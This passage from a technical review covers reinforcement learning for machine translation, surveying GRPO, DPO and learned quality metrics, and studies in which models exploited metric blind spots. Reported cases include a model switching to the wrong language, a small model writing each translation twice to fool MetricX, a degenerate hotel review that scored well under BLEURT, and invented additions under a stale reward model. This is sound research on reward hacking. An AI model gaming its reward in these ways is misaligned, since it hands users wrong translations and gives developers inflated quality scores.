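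Many developers use little or no KL penalty. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) set the penalty's weight, β, to 0 because they found that the penalty kept the model from exploring responses of different lengths. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues tried four values of β from 0 to 0.05, and the best chrF++ scores differed by only 0.19 points in Basque and 0.61 in Traditional Chinese. They attribute this to training only LoRA adapters, a small set of added weights, while keeping the original model frozen. They may be right about overall quality, but one wrong digit hardly affects chrF++, so the experiment can't show whether a KL penalty helps keep doses correct.

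Another way to limit drift is to average the model's parameters from before and after reinforcement learning. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* does this to keep most of the gain while undoing some of the drift that the reward caused.

Wang, Meng and Zhou (2026) saw such drift in *DeepTrans*, where they trained a model to translate English literature into Chinese with a β of 0.001. The reward came mainly from another LLM, which graded each translation from 0 to 100. Halfway through training, after 300 steps, the model was writing in the style of classical Chinese poetry, apparently because the grader gave that style high marks. By step 600 it had returned to modern Chinese. When the researchers replaced the 100-point scale with a 3-point one, the classical style grew stronger instead. A change of style is easy to spot, but a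 grader's bias about content could affect a model in the same way. Versions from the same training run can also differ a great deal, so a tester needs to examine the exact version that will be used.

### From minimum risk training to GRPO

The minimum risk training of Shen and colleagues already had most of these elements. For each source sentence, it sampled up to 100 translations and scored them with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an output shares with the reference translation. On Chinese–English test sets, this method gained up to 7.20 BLEU points over ordinary training. Two evaluators also compared 100 pairs of translations without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred the translation from minimum risk training in about 54% of cases and the one from ordinary training in about 23%.

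Reinforcement learning improved the BLEU score of a 2016 system mentioned in *Neural Machine Translation*, but human evaluation showed no improvement. BLEU also penalises good translations that use different words from the reference, so researchers turned to metrics learned from human ratings. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) used COMET and COMET-QE, a version that needs no reference, as rewards. Both worked better than BLEU, and the resulting models improved on BLEU-type metrics as well as learned ones.

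Learned metrics brought new weaknesses, though. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on one such metric until the model produced the same garbled German hotel review for hundreds of unrelated English sentences. The metric still scored the review well.

Ramos and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which normally trains a second network, about as large as the translation model, to predict the reward. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward as the baseline, so it needs much less memory. However, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it usually needs more samples per source, because each output's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other outputs in its group.

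GRPO has since spread to specialised translation. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) applies it to legal texts and measures quality with chrF, a score based on shared character sequences. This is a worrying choice for law because "shall" and "shall not" share most of their characters. Other developers combine several scores so that one can compensate for another's flaws. *CAT-Translate* (2026) does this for Japanese and English, and warns that a model in training can exploit flaws in MetricX-24, a leading learned metric. Google used a metric from the same family to train TranslateGemma.

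### Learning from pairs

Preference optimisation replaces the group with a pair: a better translation, y⁺, and a worse one, y⁻. The best-known version, Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), minimises this loss:

−log σ( β × [ log(π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ] )

Each fraction shows how much a translation's probability has changed since training began. σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The loss depends only on the gap between the two translations' changes and falls as that gap widens, so both translations can become less likely as long as the worse one falls proportionally further.

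The developer's choice of pairs therefore matters as much as the choice of reward does in GRPO. If a program pairs the highest-scoring warfarin translation with the lowest-scoring one, the model learns to imitate the 50 mg version. A pharmacist could instead pair the correct fluent sentence with the 50 mg sentence and mark the correct one as preferred. These differ only in the dose, so training acts almost entirely on the number. GRPO rarely isolates an error this precisely because it gives the whole sentence a single score.

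The drawback is that the pairs usually come from the model as it was before training. *DeepSeekMath* calls this offline sampling, in contrast to GRPO's online sampling from the model as it changes. In its experiments with a simpler method on mathematics problems, the two did about equally well at first, but online sampling did clearly better later. Content errors are another reason to prefer online sampling. If the model starts softening "must not" to "should not" halfway through training, a fixed set of old pairs may contain no example of that error.

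*Better Literary Translation* (2026) tries both DPO-type training and GRPO. Its GRPO reward combines a learned score, BLEU and a check on the output's format.

### Does the reward do the work?

All of this assumes that the model improves because of the reward, which Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) doubted in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. A model mostly samples tokens that it already considers likely. If those tokens receive positive rewards, training raises their probability further, even when the model ranks a better token lower. The researchers called this the peakiness effect and suspected that it explained much of the reported improvement.

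In an experiment on German–English translation, training with a BLEU-based reward raised the model's BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. Giving every output the same reward of 1, which carried no information, raised the score almost as much, to 30.72.

In a simulation of choosing a single token, the best token had a reward of 2, ten initially likely tokens had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. Within 100,000 steps, the best token became the most likely only if it had started as the second most likely. If it had started below fourth, its probability barely rose even after a million steps. In the real translation model, when the correct token wasn't already the most likely, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

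Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied with a wider set of experiments in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They agreed that gains are small, around half a BLEU point, when a model trains on the kind of text it was already trained on. But they also adapted a model trained on general text to a different collection, where it had more to learn. The model started at 20.35 BLEU. Informative rewards raised its score to as much as 24.86 with a simple method and 27.08 with minimum risk training, while a constant reward left it unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning on reference translations, which the other methods did not train on directly, reached 29.38.

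Much of the improvement came from allowing negative rewards. Subtracting the average of past rewards, which made below-average outputs less likely, added almost 2 BLEU points to the simple method. GRPO does something similar by subtracting the group's mean reward. This also rules out the constant-reward effect, because if every output earns 1, every advantage is zero and the reward does not change the model.

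More recent results also suggest that the reward matters. Feng and colleagues trained copies of the same small LLM on English–Chinese translation with different rewards. With BLEU as the reward, the model's BLEU score rose from 15.90 to 33.70, and its score on COMETKiwi, a quality estimation model, rose from 52.05 to 60.58. With COMETKiwi as the reward, BLEU rose to 24.32 and COMETKiwi to 69.75. Each of these two copies scored higher than the other on the measure it was trained to raise, which sharpening existing preferences can't explain.

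The reward matters more than Choshen and colleagues suspected, but their point about unlikely tokens still applies. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) trained an LLM with GRPO to translate languages it had not seen before. Without a dictionary or example sentences in the prompt, the model stopped improving after about 50 steps and stayed close to its original level. With them, it kept improving throughout training. The model could learn to use information in the prompt through reinforcement learning, but it couldn't learn what the words meant from a score alone. Similarly, a model that has never learned the English name of a rare drug is unlikely to find it by trial and error.

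Rare errors are hard to train away because the model must make a mistake during training before a penalty can discourage it. If the model writes 50 mg in 2% of its translations of the warfarin instruction, a group of eight translations has about a 15% chance of containing the error. If it makes the error once in a thousand translations, the chance is 0.8%. For a rare dose error, a developer may do better to write training pairs that contain it than to wait for the model to produce it.

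## What automatic quality scores fail to notice

When a model mistranslates a dose during training, reinforcement learning discourages the error only if it lowers the reward. Many developers compute that reward with a learned metric, which is trained on human ratings. These metrics agree with human judges better than word-matching scores such as BLEU do, but their scores can barely change when a digit or name is wrong.

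Developers often evaluate the finished model with the same metrics that supplied the reward during fine-tuning, or with closely related ones. Training can therefore leave in errors that barely affect the score, and the evaluation can miss them too.

### From a sentence pair to a number

MetricX-25, which Google Translate researchers entered in WMT's 2025 evaluation task, is a recent example. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, built it from Gemma 3, an open LLM with 12 billion parameters. The network reads the source, the output and (if there is one) the reference as a single text. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context, and averages the vectors. A final layer converts the average into an estimate of the human score:

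score = f( (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n )

Here hᵢ is the vector for token i, n is the number of tokens, and f is the final layer. If the text has 40 tokens and only one vector changes, the average moves by a fortieth of the difference between the old and new vectors. The vectors for "5" and "50" may also be similar, since both are numbers in the same kind of sentence.

The metric can still detect a changed number despite averaging. Each vector depends on the surrounding text, so a network that has learned to compare the 5 in the source with the 50 in the output can change many vectors at once. But it has to learn this from its training data, which does little to teach it. Juraska and colleagues trained MetricX-25 on WMT scores, first on overall ratings, mostly by non-experts, and then on a mixture of those ratings and MQM scores. They added a small share of artificial examples, such as fluent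 but unrelated translations.

These MQM scores generally give every major error the same weight, so even a metric that predicted them perfectly would penalize a mistranslation that makes a drug dose ten times too high no more than any other major error.

### The tests of 2022

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) looked for bad translations that COMET overrates. They had a model translate each sentence 100 times, used COMET to compare every version with the others, and kept the version with the highest average score. This is called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. In one German source, a musician called Green left a band in 1970, but in the English version chosen using COMET, he left in 1980.

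They repeated the selection with other metrics, translating between German and English, and checked the numbers in the translations by hand. With BLEU or chrF++, about 4.5% of the numbers were wrong, compared with 7.2% for a 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for a 2021 version trained to predict MQM scores.

Next they altered correct translations one detail at a time. On average, the 2020 version's score fell by 0.037 for a changed number, 0.068 for a changed name and 0.232 for a changed ordinary noun. Replacing a single digit in a German translation lowered the score by only 0.011. The scores of two correct human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111, so normal variation between good translations could easily hide a wrong digit.

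Amrhein and Sennrich then retrained COMET with about 61,000 artificial examples of wrong numbers and names. This helped, but the retrained metric still selected more of these errors than BLEU or chrF++ did. Its agreement with human rankings of translation systems hardly changed, which suggests that a metric's overall agreement with human judges is a poor guide to how it handles numbers.

Two larger test sets from the same year covered more metrics. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) planted 35 kinds of error in English translations from ten languages and tested 14 metrics. Most learned metrics scored the correct version higher in about 95% of cases or more, compared with 79% for BLEU. But a wrong number lowered scores less than repeating the last word four times did. As a share of the drop for an empty translation, the drop was between 0.4% and 7% for the wrong number and between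 9% and 72% for the repeated word, depending on the metric.

COMET-QE was the only one of the 14 metrics tested that was both reference-free and trained on human scores. It penalised swapped words more than a replaced name or an added "not", and it was no better than chance at distinguishing a correct translation from an unrelated one.

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) contains 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs. Some test whether a metric can recognise a correct translation worded differently from the reference. In one, the reference lists Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna as influences on an album. The wrong translation copies the reference but changes Madonna to "Garza", while the correct one keeps all three names and rephrases the rest. As the wrong translations became more similar to the reference and the correct ones less similar, reference-based metrics got worse much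 faster than QE metrics, which don't use a reference.

In another group of examples, the wrong translations shared most of their words with the reference but swapped facts, such as which congress took place in Oslo and which in Zurich. Reference-based metrics scored the correct translation higher only slightly more than half the time on average, and QE metrics did so about 62% of the time. QE has an advantage as a reward here because it doesn't measure overlap with a reference. Both types of metric were worse at detecting additions than omissions, scoring the correct translation higher in about 64% of the addition examples and 86% of the omission examples.

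Newer models have replaced most of these metrics, so the exact figures are now history.

### REBEAL: errors in the reference

Kim and colleagues' benchmark, REBEAL, plants errors in the human reference and leaves the machine translation unchanged. It covers translation from English into German, Chinese and Korean, with 705 passages per language pair and seven kinds of corruption. Native speakers who compared samples of the clean and corrupted references preferred the clean version 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties.

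Three of the benchmark's eight metrics are QE models that don't use the reference, so corrupting it can't change their scores. The other five are chrF (chrF++ for German and Korean), BERTScore (which compares the vectors of words in the output and the reference), and three metrics trained on human ratings (UniTE, XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL). The table shows the percentage of passages, averaged over the three languages, in which the same translation scored higher against the corrupted reference than against the clean one.

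| Corruption of the reference | chrF | BERTScore | UniTE | XCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Untranslated source words | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Text in a third language | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| Neighbouring passage instead of the right one | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Neighbouring passage added | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Reversed negation | 6 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
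| Swapped names | 98 | 95 | 65 | 27 | 23 |

Swapped names stand out for every metric. XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL have more trouble with them when a passage contains fewer. In the passages with the fewest swaps, the corrupted reference gave the higher score 38% of the time for XCOMET-XXL and 30% for MetricX-24-XXL, compared with 9% and 12% in the passages with the most. Real references are more like the passages with few swaps, because 87% of those with a marked name error have exactly one.

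The swaps also affected comparisons between translation systems. Kim and colleagues ranked nine systems with clean references and with corrupted ones. Swapped names reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 system pairs with chrF, and of 1 to 3 pairs with XCOMET-XXL or MetricX-24-XXL.

The 98% figure for chrF needs caution. Swapping names raised chrF by 43 points out of 100 on average, yet replacing a correct name in the reference should normally reduce its overlap with a correct translation. The example Kim and colleagues print may explain the rise. The English source, about a battery that lasts four hours, contains no name, but the corrupted German reference adds "Weber" and rewords the rest of the sentence. If many corrupted references were reworded like this, some may have come closer to the machine translation. That could distort the results for the learned metrics too.

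A test with natural errors supports part of the finding. Kim and colleagues took human translations with no marked errors from WMT's 2024 data and scored them against a second human translation as the reference. When the reference also had no marked errors, chrF had a weak positive correlation with human scores (0.14), but when the reference had errors, the correlation turned negative (−0.16). XCOMET-XXL's correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.25. But COMETKiwi-XXL, which doesn't use a reference, fell by the same amount, so the passages whose references had errors were probably just harder to score.

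REBEAL has a more basic limit for anyone choosing a reward, because it corrupts the reference rather than the output. A metric that checked the source and correctly ignored a wrong name in the reference would score the translation nearly the same with either the correct or the corrupted reference, and small random differences could decide which score was higher. The benchmark can't fully distinguish such a metric from one that misses the wrong name. It provides only indirect evidence about QE rewards.

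### Errors in the output

The closest test of a QE reward is *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026), which compares correct English–Greek translations with versions containing a planted error. COMETKiwi scored the correct version higher in 94.49% of pairs overall. It did so in 100% of pairs with unsupported additions, 99.33% with changed negation and 98.67% with changed names, but only 89.33% with changed numbers and 72.00% with changed dates and times.

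These results are far better than COMET-QE's in 2022, and they don't support the idea that names are the main weakness of QE. For COMETKiwi, dates and numbers seem to be a bigger problem than names, at least in this language pair. Dates aren't inherently hard to compare, since five general-purpose models that only measure how similar two texts are in meaning got between 93.33% and 100% of the date pairs right.

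Even when a reward ranks the correct translation higher, the gap may be too small to outweigh other differences between outputs. For hallucinations, COMETKiwi scored the correct version an average of 0.0639 higher than the wrong one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Outputs in a GRPO group also differ in style, and a stylistic advantage of 0.07 would outweigh that gap. When the outputs are otherwise equally good, though, GRPO magnifies even a small gap by dividing by the standard deviation. A reward that almost always ranks negation correctly could therefore teach a model to preserve it, while one that fails to favour the correct date in 28% of pairs gives a much noisier signal.

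Results from one language pair may not carry over to another. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) altered texts in several Indian languages and measured how much COMET's score fell. Changing negation lowered the score a lot in Tamil and Telugu but little in the other languages. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) reports that every metric it tested scored a reasonable translation above an unrelated or scrambled one. But the metrics were weak at detecting wrong tenses, substituted titles and old words translated in their modern sense, and none was reliable for every kind of error.

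Some researchers don't use these scores to check meaning. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) uses COMET and COMETKiwi only for overall quality and has an LLM judge whether each translation keeps the negation. By that measure, the models it tested preserved negation accurately, though slightly less so in negated sentences than in positive ones.

A developer can test a reward before training with it, using a few hundred correct translations in the relevant language and subject. Each translation is paired with a copy that has a wrong dose, a wrong date, or a "not" added or removed. The developer measures how often the correct version scores higher, then compares the average gap with the usual difference between two correct translations, as Amrhein and Sennrich did. This comparison shows whether the reward is likely to distinguish errors from differences in style.

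### A high score against any reference

A metric can also overrate text that has nothing to do with the source. In the best-known case, Yan and colleagues trained a model on BLEURT, a learned metric that compares the output with a reference, and the model produced a garbled German hotel review. The review scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against the letter "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation.

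The trained model translated 689 of the 3,003 English test sentences as one version of the review, and another 386 as a nearly identical version. BLEURT scores rose by 15% during training while BLEU scores dropped to zero. Training on another metric, BARTScore, produced outputs that repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

The review seems to have come from the model's training data, which included many hotel reviews and so made such sentences easy to produce. BLEURT's own training data drew on similar texts and included much artificial material, which Yan and colleagues suspect made BLEURT score such sentences too highly.

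Anyone who read the outputs would have noticed this failure, and the other metrics in the experiment showed it too, except BARTScore, which fell only modestly. Subtler distortions are harder to catch by comparing metrics, because metrics built on the same pretrained network tend to rise and fall together. When Yan and colleagues trained on COMET instead, COMET rose by 13% and UniTE, which is built on the same network, rose by 10 or 11%, while BLEU fell by 15%. The fall in BLEU may only reflect different wording, but the rise in UniTE is only weak evidence that the translations improved.

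### When related metrics agree

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference. It occurs when a metric influences a model's outputs and the same metric or a related one is then used to evaluate them. The influence is direct when developers use the metric to choose among finished translations, and indirect when it affects the model's parameters through the choice of training data or through preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning with a metric as the reward also influences outputs indirectly.

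In an English–Chinese test, Pombal and colleagues used COMET to choose among 20 translations of each sentence. The chosen translations scored 88.38 on COMET, up from 87.22 for the model's ordinary output. COMETKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX scores also improved, but chrF fell from 43.23 to 39.75 and BLEU from 44.46 to 40.21. Comparisons with human scores confirmed that COMET overrated translations it had helped to choose. Choosing with BLEURT instead distorted COMET scores in a similar way, though less strongly.

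Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) checked whether people could see the improvement in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They generated 128 translations of each sentence with Gemini 1.0 Pro and used various metrics to pick one. Selection with MetricX cut the average MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.66. It also raised the XCOMET-XXL score from 82.3 to 85.5 and the score from a large version of COMETKiwi from 76.8 to 79.0. A developer who saw all three learned metrics improve would probably conclude that the translations were better.

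Human raters didn't confirm it. They marked errors in translations of 400 passages in each of six language pairs, and selection with a single metric did no better than greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most likely token at each step. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the metrics may have scored fluent but inaccurate candidates too highly. Choosing the translation with the best average rank across a varied set of metrics did beat greedy decoding. Combining different kinds of metric therefore seems to help, but it can't detect errors that none of them picks up. With REBEAL, for example, Kim and colleagues found that the gap between XCOMET-XXL and its QE counterpart detected swapped names no better than chance.

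Gains can be real despite interference. Kovacs and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people preferred translations selected with a metric. When Pombal and colleagues used metrics only to filter training data, most other metrics, including BLEU and chrF, rated the resulting models above one trained on random data. But each filtering metric gave its highest score to the model trained on data selected with that metric, so the scores couldn't be used to tell which filter was best.

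Pombal and colleagues expect indirect interference to be weaker than direct interference. That may be true of data filtering, but it is doubtful for long reinforcement-learning runs, which repeatedly push the model towards the metric. The hotel review came from training, and its distortion is more extreme than any that Pombal or Kovacs and their colleagues report from selection.

MINTADJUST, developed by Pombal and colleagues, partly corrects the inflated score. It learns to predict the interfering metric's score from a set of other metrics, using translations from models that the interfering metric did not influence. The prediction then replaces the inflated score. On WMT's 2024 data, MINTADJUST ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics in most language pairs. But the adjusted score depends entirely on the other metrics, so if a wrong date doesn't change any of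 them, the adjusted score won't change either.

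## Experiments in which reinforcement learning made content errors worse

A metric's blind spot harms training only if the model learns to exploit it. To show this, researchers must compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with nothing else changed. If they add a second run with a different reward, they can also tell whether the reward or the method caused the problem.

### Output in the wrong language

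Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, wanted to improve translation into languages that have few human translations to learn from, so they trained on source texts alone, with a QE score as the reward. The score came from MetricX-24 in its reference-free mode and ranged from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). Their main starting model was LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open LLM that covers about 100 languages. In each GRPO step, the model produced eight translations of a sentence. The researchers trained two more copies of the model with extra checks in the reward, and tested all of them on 1,414 combinations of source and target language.

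| | Starting model | QE reward alone | QE and language check | Full repaired reward | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output in the wrong language | 7.67% | 92.43% | 3.96% | 4.44% | 0% |
| Average length in tokens | 83 | 40 | 79 | 65 | 62 |

When the QE score was the only reward, the share of output in the wrong language rose from about one in thirteen to more than nine in ten. The input to MetricX did not include the requested language. For one English sentence about the safety of gymnasts that was to be translated into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase scored −3.08, both close to the top of the 25-point scale.

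Another faulty output was in Chinese, as requested, but added a claim that isn't in the source: that athletes could concentrate on training and competition without worrying about safety. The reward gave no protection against this kind of plausible addition. The translation scored −2.05, the best of the four faulty outputs that Liu and colleagues print.

The fourth fault arose because MetricX takes the source, the output and any reference as a single text. When the researchers trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on the QE score, it learned to write every translation twice. MetricX apparently processed the second copy as a reference that the first copy matched perfectly. The larger models did not learn to do this.

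The fall in average length to 40 tokens may not reflect omissions. Most tokenisers split English into fewer pieces than they do many other languages, so a model that often copies or paraphrases English sources will write shorter output without leaving anything out. The table also has no count of invented or missing facts. All three runs used the same starting model, training data and method, and the two with a language check ended with less wrong-language output than the starting model. These results show that a fault in the reward caused the wrong-language output, and that reinforcement learning amplified the fault.

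### What the repaired reward can and cannot see

The repaired method, called WALAR, adds two checks to the QE score:

reward = −25, if the output is in the wrong language

reward = MetricX score + 20 × F1, otherwise

A language-identification program makes the first decision. A second program masks fragments in other languages so the model gets no credit for copying source words into its output.

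F1 measures how completely the words of the source and the output match. An aligner represents each word as a vector and pairs words that are similar in meaning and context. Precision is the share of output words that have a partner in the source, and it falls when the model adds material. Recall is the share of source words that have a partner in the output, and it falls when the model leaves something out. F1 combines the two, and here it simplifies to

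F1 = 2 × aligned pairs / (source words + output words)

The German warfarin instruction has 12 words. The next table shows what the alignment term would do to four translations of it, assuming a perfect aligner and counting whole words instead of tokens.

| Output | Words | Aligned pairs | F1 | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 13 | 12 | 0.960 | none |
| "in the evening" added | 16 | 12 | 0.857 | −2.06 |
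| "not" dropped | 12 | 11 | 0.917 | −0.87 |
| 50 mg instead of 5 mg | 13 | 12 | 0.960 | none |

The penalty depends on how many words have no aligned counterpart, not on how dangerous the change is. Turning the limit into a permission receives less than half the penalty of the fairly harmless addition. The tenfold overdose receives no penalty, because "50" stands where "5" should be and an aligner would almost certainly pair them. Liu and colleagues count two words as a pair when their similarity exceeds 0.001 in both directions, a threshold low enough to pair heparin with warfarin too. The model would still depend on MetricX for doses and drug names.

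The repair improved general translation quality. The model's average spBLEU, a version of BLEU designed for many languages, rose from 17.27 to 19.49. Its average mark from Gemini 3 Flash, which graded the translations against references, rose from 57.25 to 67.03. Human judges also compared translations from the starting and repaired models, presented in no fixed order. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred the repaired model in 42% of cases and the starting model in 24%. From English into Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%.

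The middle run, which had the language check but no word alignment, produced outputs averaging 79 tokens, compared with 62 for the references. Liu and colleagues blame over-translation for its poor spBLEU, yet it scored slightly higher on XCOMET than the fully repaired model. When they raised the weight of the alignment term from 0 to 20, spBLEU improved from 12.88 to 19.71, but the average MetricX score worsened from −4.38 to −5.27. A developer who chose the weight by MetricX would therefore have set it to zero and kept the over-translation.

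### A reward model that goes out of date

A reward can also be accurate at the start of training and lose its accuracy later. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) saw this in *RIVAL* when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Chat to translate colloquial Chinese video subtitles into English. They first trained a reward model, a second network that scores translations, on pairs of one translation by GPT-4o and one by Qwen before this training. The reward model learned to score the GPT-4o translation higher. It ranked 99.5% of pairs correctly, which the researchers attribute to how similar the examples were.

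Qwen was then trained with GRPO against this fixed reward model. The reward rose throughout, and the length of the translations looked normal. But when GPT-4o judged Qwen's translations against its own, the gap in quality first narrowed and then widened again. Qwen had started adding content that was not in the source, and the reward model scored these translations highly. The result was worse than that of supervised fine-tuning on the same source texts.

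Li and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, meaning that Qwen's outputs had moved away from the examples they had trained the reward model on. Those examples included the mistakes Qwen made before reinforcement learning but none of the ones it picked up during it, so the reward model had never learned to mark the new mistakes down.

Their remedy, RIVAL, retrains the reward model after each round of reinforcement learning, using Qwen's latest translations mixed with some older ones, and then trains Qwen again. The table gives the subtitle results, averaged over three runs.

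| Model | Accuracy, judged by GPT-4o | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen | 2.52 | 64.03 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.97 | 65.89 |
| RIVAL, first round | 2.69 | 65.22 |
| RIVAL, second round | 3.28 | 66.27 |
| RIVAL, third round | 3.06 | 66.49 |
| GPT-4o's own translations | 3.99 | 66.82 |

In the first round, the reward model was trained only on the untrained Qwen's translations. Accuracy still ended above its starting level, but it was lower than with supervised fine-tuning and, in the pilot run, lower than it had been earlier in training. The third round is more troubling because accuracy fell from 3.28 to 3.06 while COMETKiwi rose. A developer who watched only COMETKiwi would have kept the less accurate model.

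The experiment isolates the effect of reinforcement learning well, but its measure of accuracy is weaker. GPT-4o both wrote the translations that the reward model learned to prefer and judged the results, so it may have favoured outputs that resembled its own. Li and colleagues give examples of invented content but do not count how often it occurs. The results on medical text are more reassuring. Li and colleagues trained the models only on Chinese–English subtitles, but accuracy on Chinese–German medical translation was 2.33 before training and between 2.33 and 2.48 after each round. Supervised fine-tuning left accuracy at 2.34 and lowered completeness from 3.19 to 2.99, while the RIVAL models' completeness stayed between 3.15 and 3.23.

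Retraining the reward model won't help if it can't recognise a good translation. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on Chinese–English passages full of idioms, slang and technical terms. For each passage, they paired an expert's translation, which they assumed was better, with the best of four machine translations, as chosen by BLEURT. Random scoring would have ranked 44.7% of the pairs correctly, and CometKiwi-XXL ranked 46.7% correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 51.3% correctly when it scored each translation separately and 88.9% when it was given both together.

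Yang and colleagues suggest that a judge with nothing to compare a translation against may rely on fluency. Judges that score translations one at a time also often give the top mark to several that differ in quality. In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of translations with identical marks. If only the faulty translation gets the top mark, training reinforces the fault.

### Rising semantic scores and falling BLEU

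In the third round of RIVAL, a QE score diverged from a judge's view of accuracy. More often, a semantic score such as COMETKiwi diverges from BLEU. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning first, on 20,000 sentence pairs from law, medicine, computing, the Koran, subtitles, news, science and web novels. They compared five rewards: BLEU, COMET, COMETKiwi, BLEU with COMET, and BLEU with COMETKiwi.

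Ye and colleagues found that when the reward was COMET or COMETKiwi alone, that score stayed high while BLEU fell rapidly. They call this reward hacking and say the model wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. When they added BLEU to COMET in the reward, both scores rose.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on news translation. With the preference-based reward alone, BLEU for English–Chinese fell from 33.34 to 31.74 and then 30.14 over three rounds, while COMETKiwi rose from 69.64 to 71.91. When they also trained the reward model to predict BLEU, BLEU rose from 34.76 to 39.39 and COMETKiwi finished slightly higher, at 72.60.

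The two experiments used the same starting model and reinforcement-learning method, so they isolate the effect of the reward. Their evidence about content errors is much less clear, because a lower BLEU score may only reflect different wording. Ye and colleagues do not count the vague paraphrases or the copied words, and they describe translation quality as improving under every reward in the caption of the chart that shows BLEU falling. Feng and colleagues also trained a Qwen model on COMETKiwi alone, but saw BLEU rise. A falling BLEU score is therefore a good reason to inspect the translations, but it does not measure how many are wrong.

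Adding BLEU to the reward doesn't fix dose errors either, since one wrong digit barely changes the BLEU score. The BLEU term mainly stops the model's wording from becoming very different from the reference's.

Ye and colleagues also used an LLM to classify the errors of their finished 14-billion-parameter model. Accuracy errors made up 55.0% of the total, compared with 49.8% to 52.6% for seven other models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. These figures do not establish that training made the model less faithful, because they are shares of each model's errors, and the trained model made proportionally fewer style errors, which raises the share of everything else. The comparison also does not include the same model before training.

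Their review of 150 of the smaller model's worst translations is more useful to a tester. This model writes out its reasoning before it translates, and in some cases it chose the right word in the reasoning but used a different one in the translation. Someone checking a dose should therefore look for it in the translation, even if the reasoning looks sound.

### A translation game in 2019

Researchers saw reinforcement learning change the meaning of text long before LLMs became the main tool for translation. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) describes a game in which one model translated French into English and another translated that English into German. Both models had already been trained to translate. The researchers then trained them further on captions for 30,000 photographs, using policy gradients, the family of reinforcement-learning methods that includes GRPO.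 They judged success by the final German translation.

The training goal did not require the English messages between the two models to keep their ordinary meaning. For example, the first model could translate the French word for cat as "dog", and the second could learn to translate "dog" as "Katze", the German word for cat. The German would then be correct even though the English was wrong. During training, the English messages drifted in meaning and grew so long that the researchers had to control their length.

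"Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding" compared two ways of keeping the English intact. One used a language model to reward normal English, and the other added a check that the English matched the photograph. "A dog is asleep on the sofa" and "A cat is asleep on the sofa" are equally good English, so a fluency check can't distinguish the right one from the wrong one, but a check against the photograph can.

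This is the purest example of semantic drift among these experiments, but it has limited relevance to today's systems. The English served as a private code between two models, whereas current training usually scores the text that a person will read. A closer modern equivalent would be a reward that measures only whether a second model can recover the source from the output.

### Worse names in TranslateGemma

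Google had professional translators mark errors in the output of TranslateGemma, a family of open translation models built from its general-purpose Gemma 3. None of the experiments above did this. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Finkelstein, Caswell and colleagues, 2026; third version, 19 January 2026) gives the results.

Translators used MQM to compare the 27-billion-parameter versions of TranslateGemma and Gemma 3 in ten language pairs, on news, social media posts and fiction. The same person rated every model's translation of a given document, which makes the comparison fairer. TranslateGemma had a lower error score in seven pairs. From English into Marathi it scored 3.1 and Gemma 3 scored 4.7, and from English into Serbian the scores were 8.7 and 10.4. In the two pairs with German as the target, the models' scores differed by no more than 0.1 points.

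The error score for Japanese-to-English translation rose from 11.6 to 13.4. Finkelstein and colleagues attribute the increase to mistranslated named entities and report that other kinds of error became less common. Penalties for names must therefore have grown by more than the net 1.8 points. The average over all ten language pairs fell from 6.43 to 5.85, so it would not have revealed this increase.

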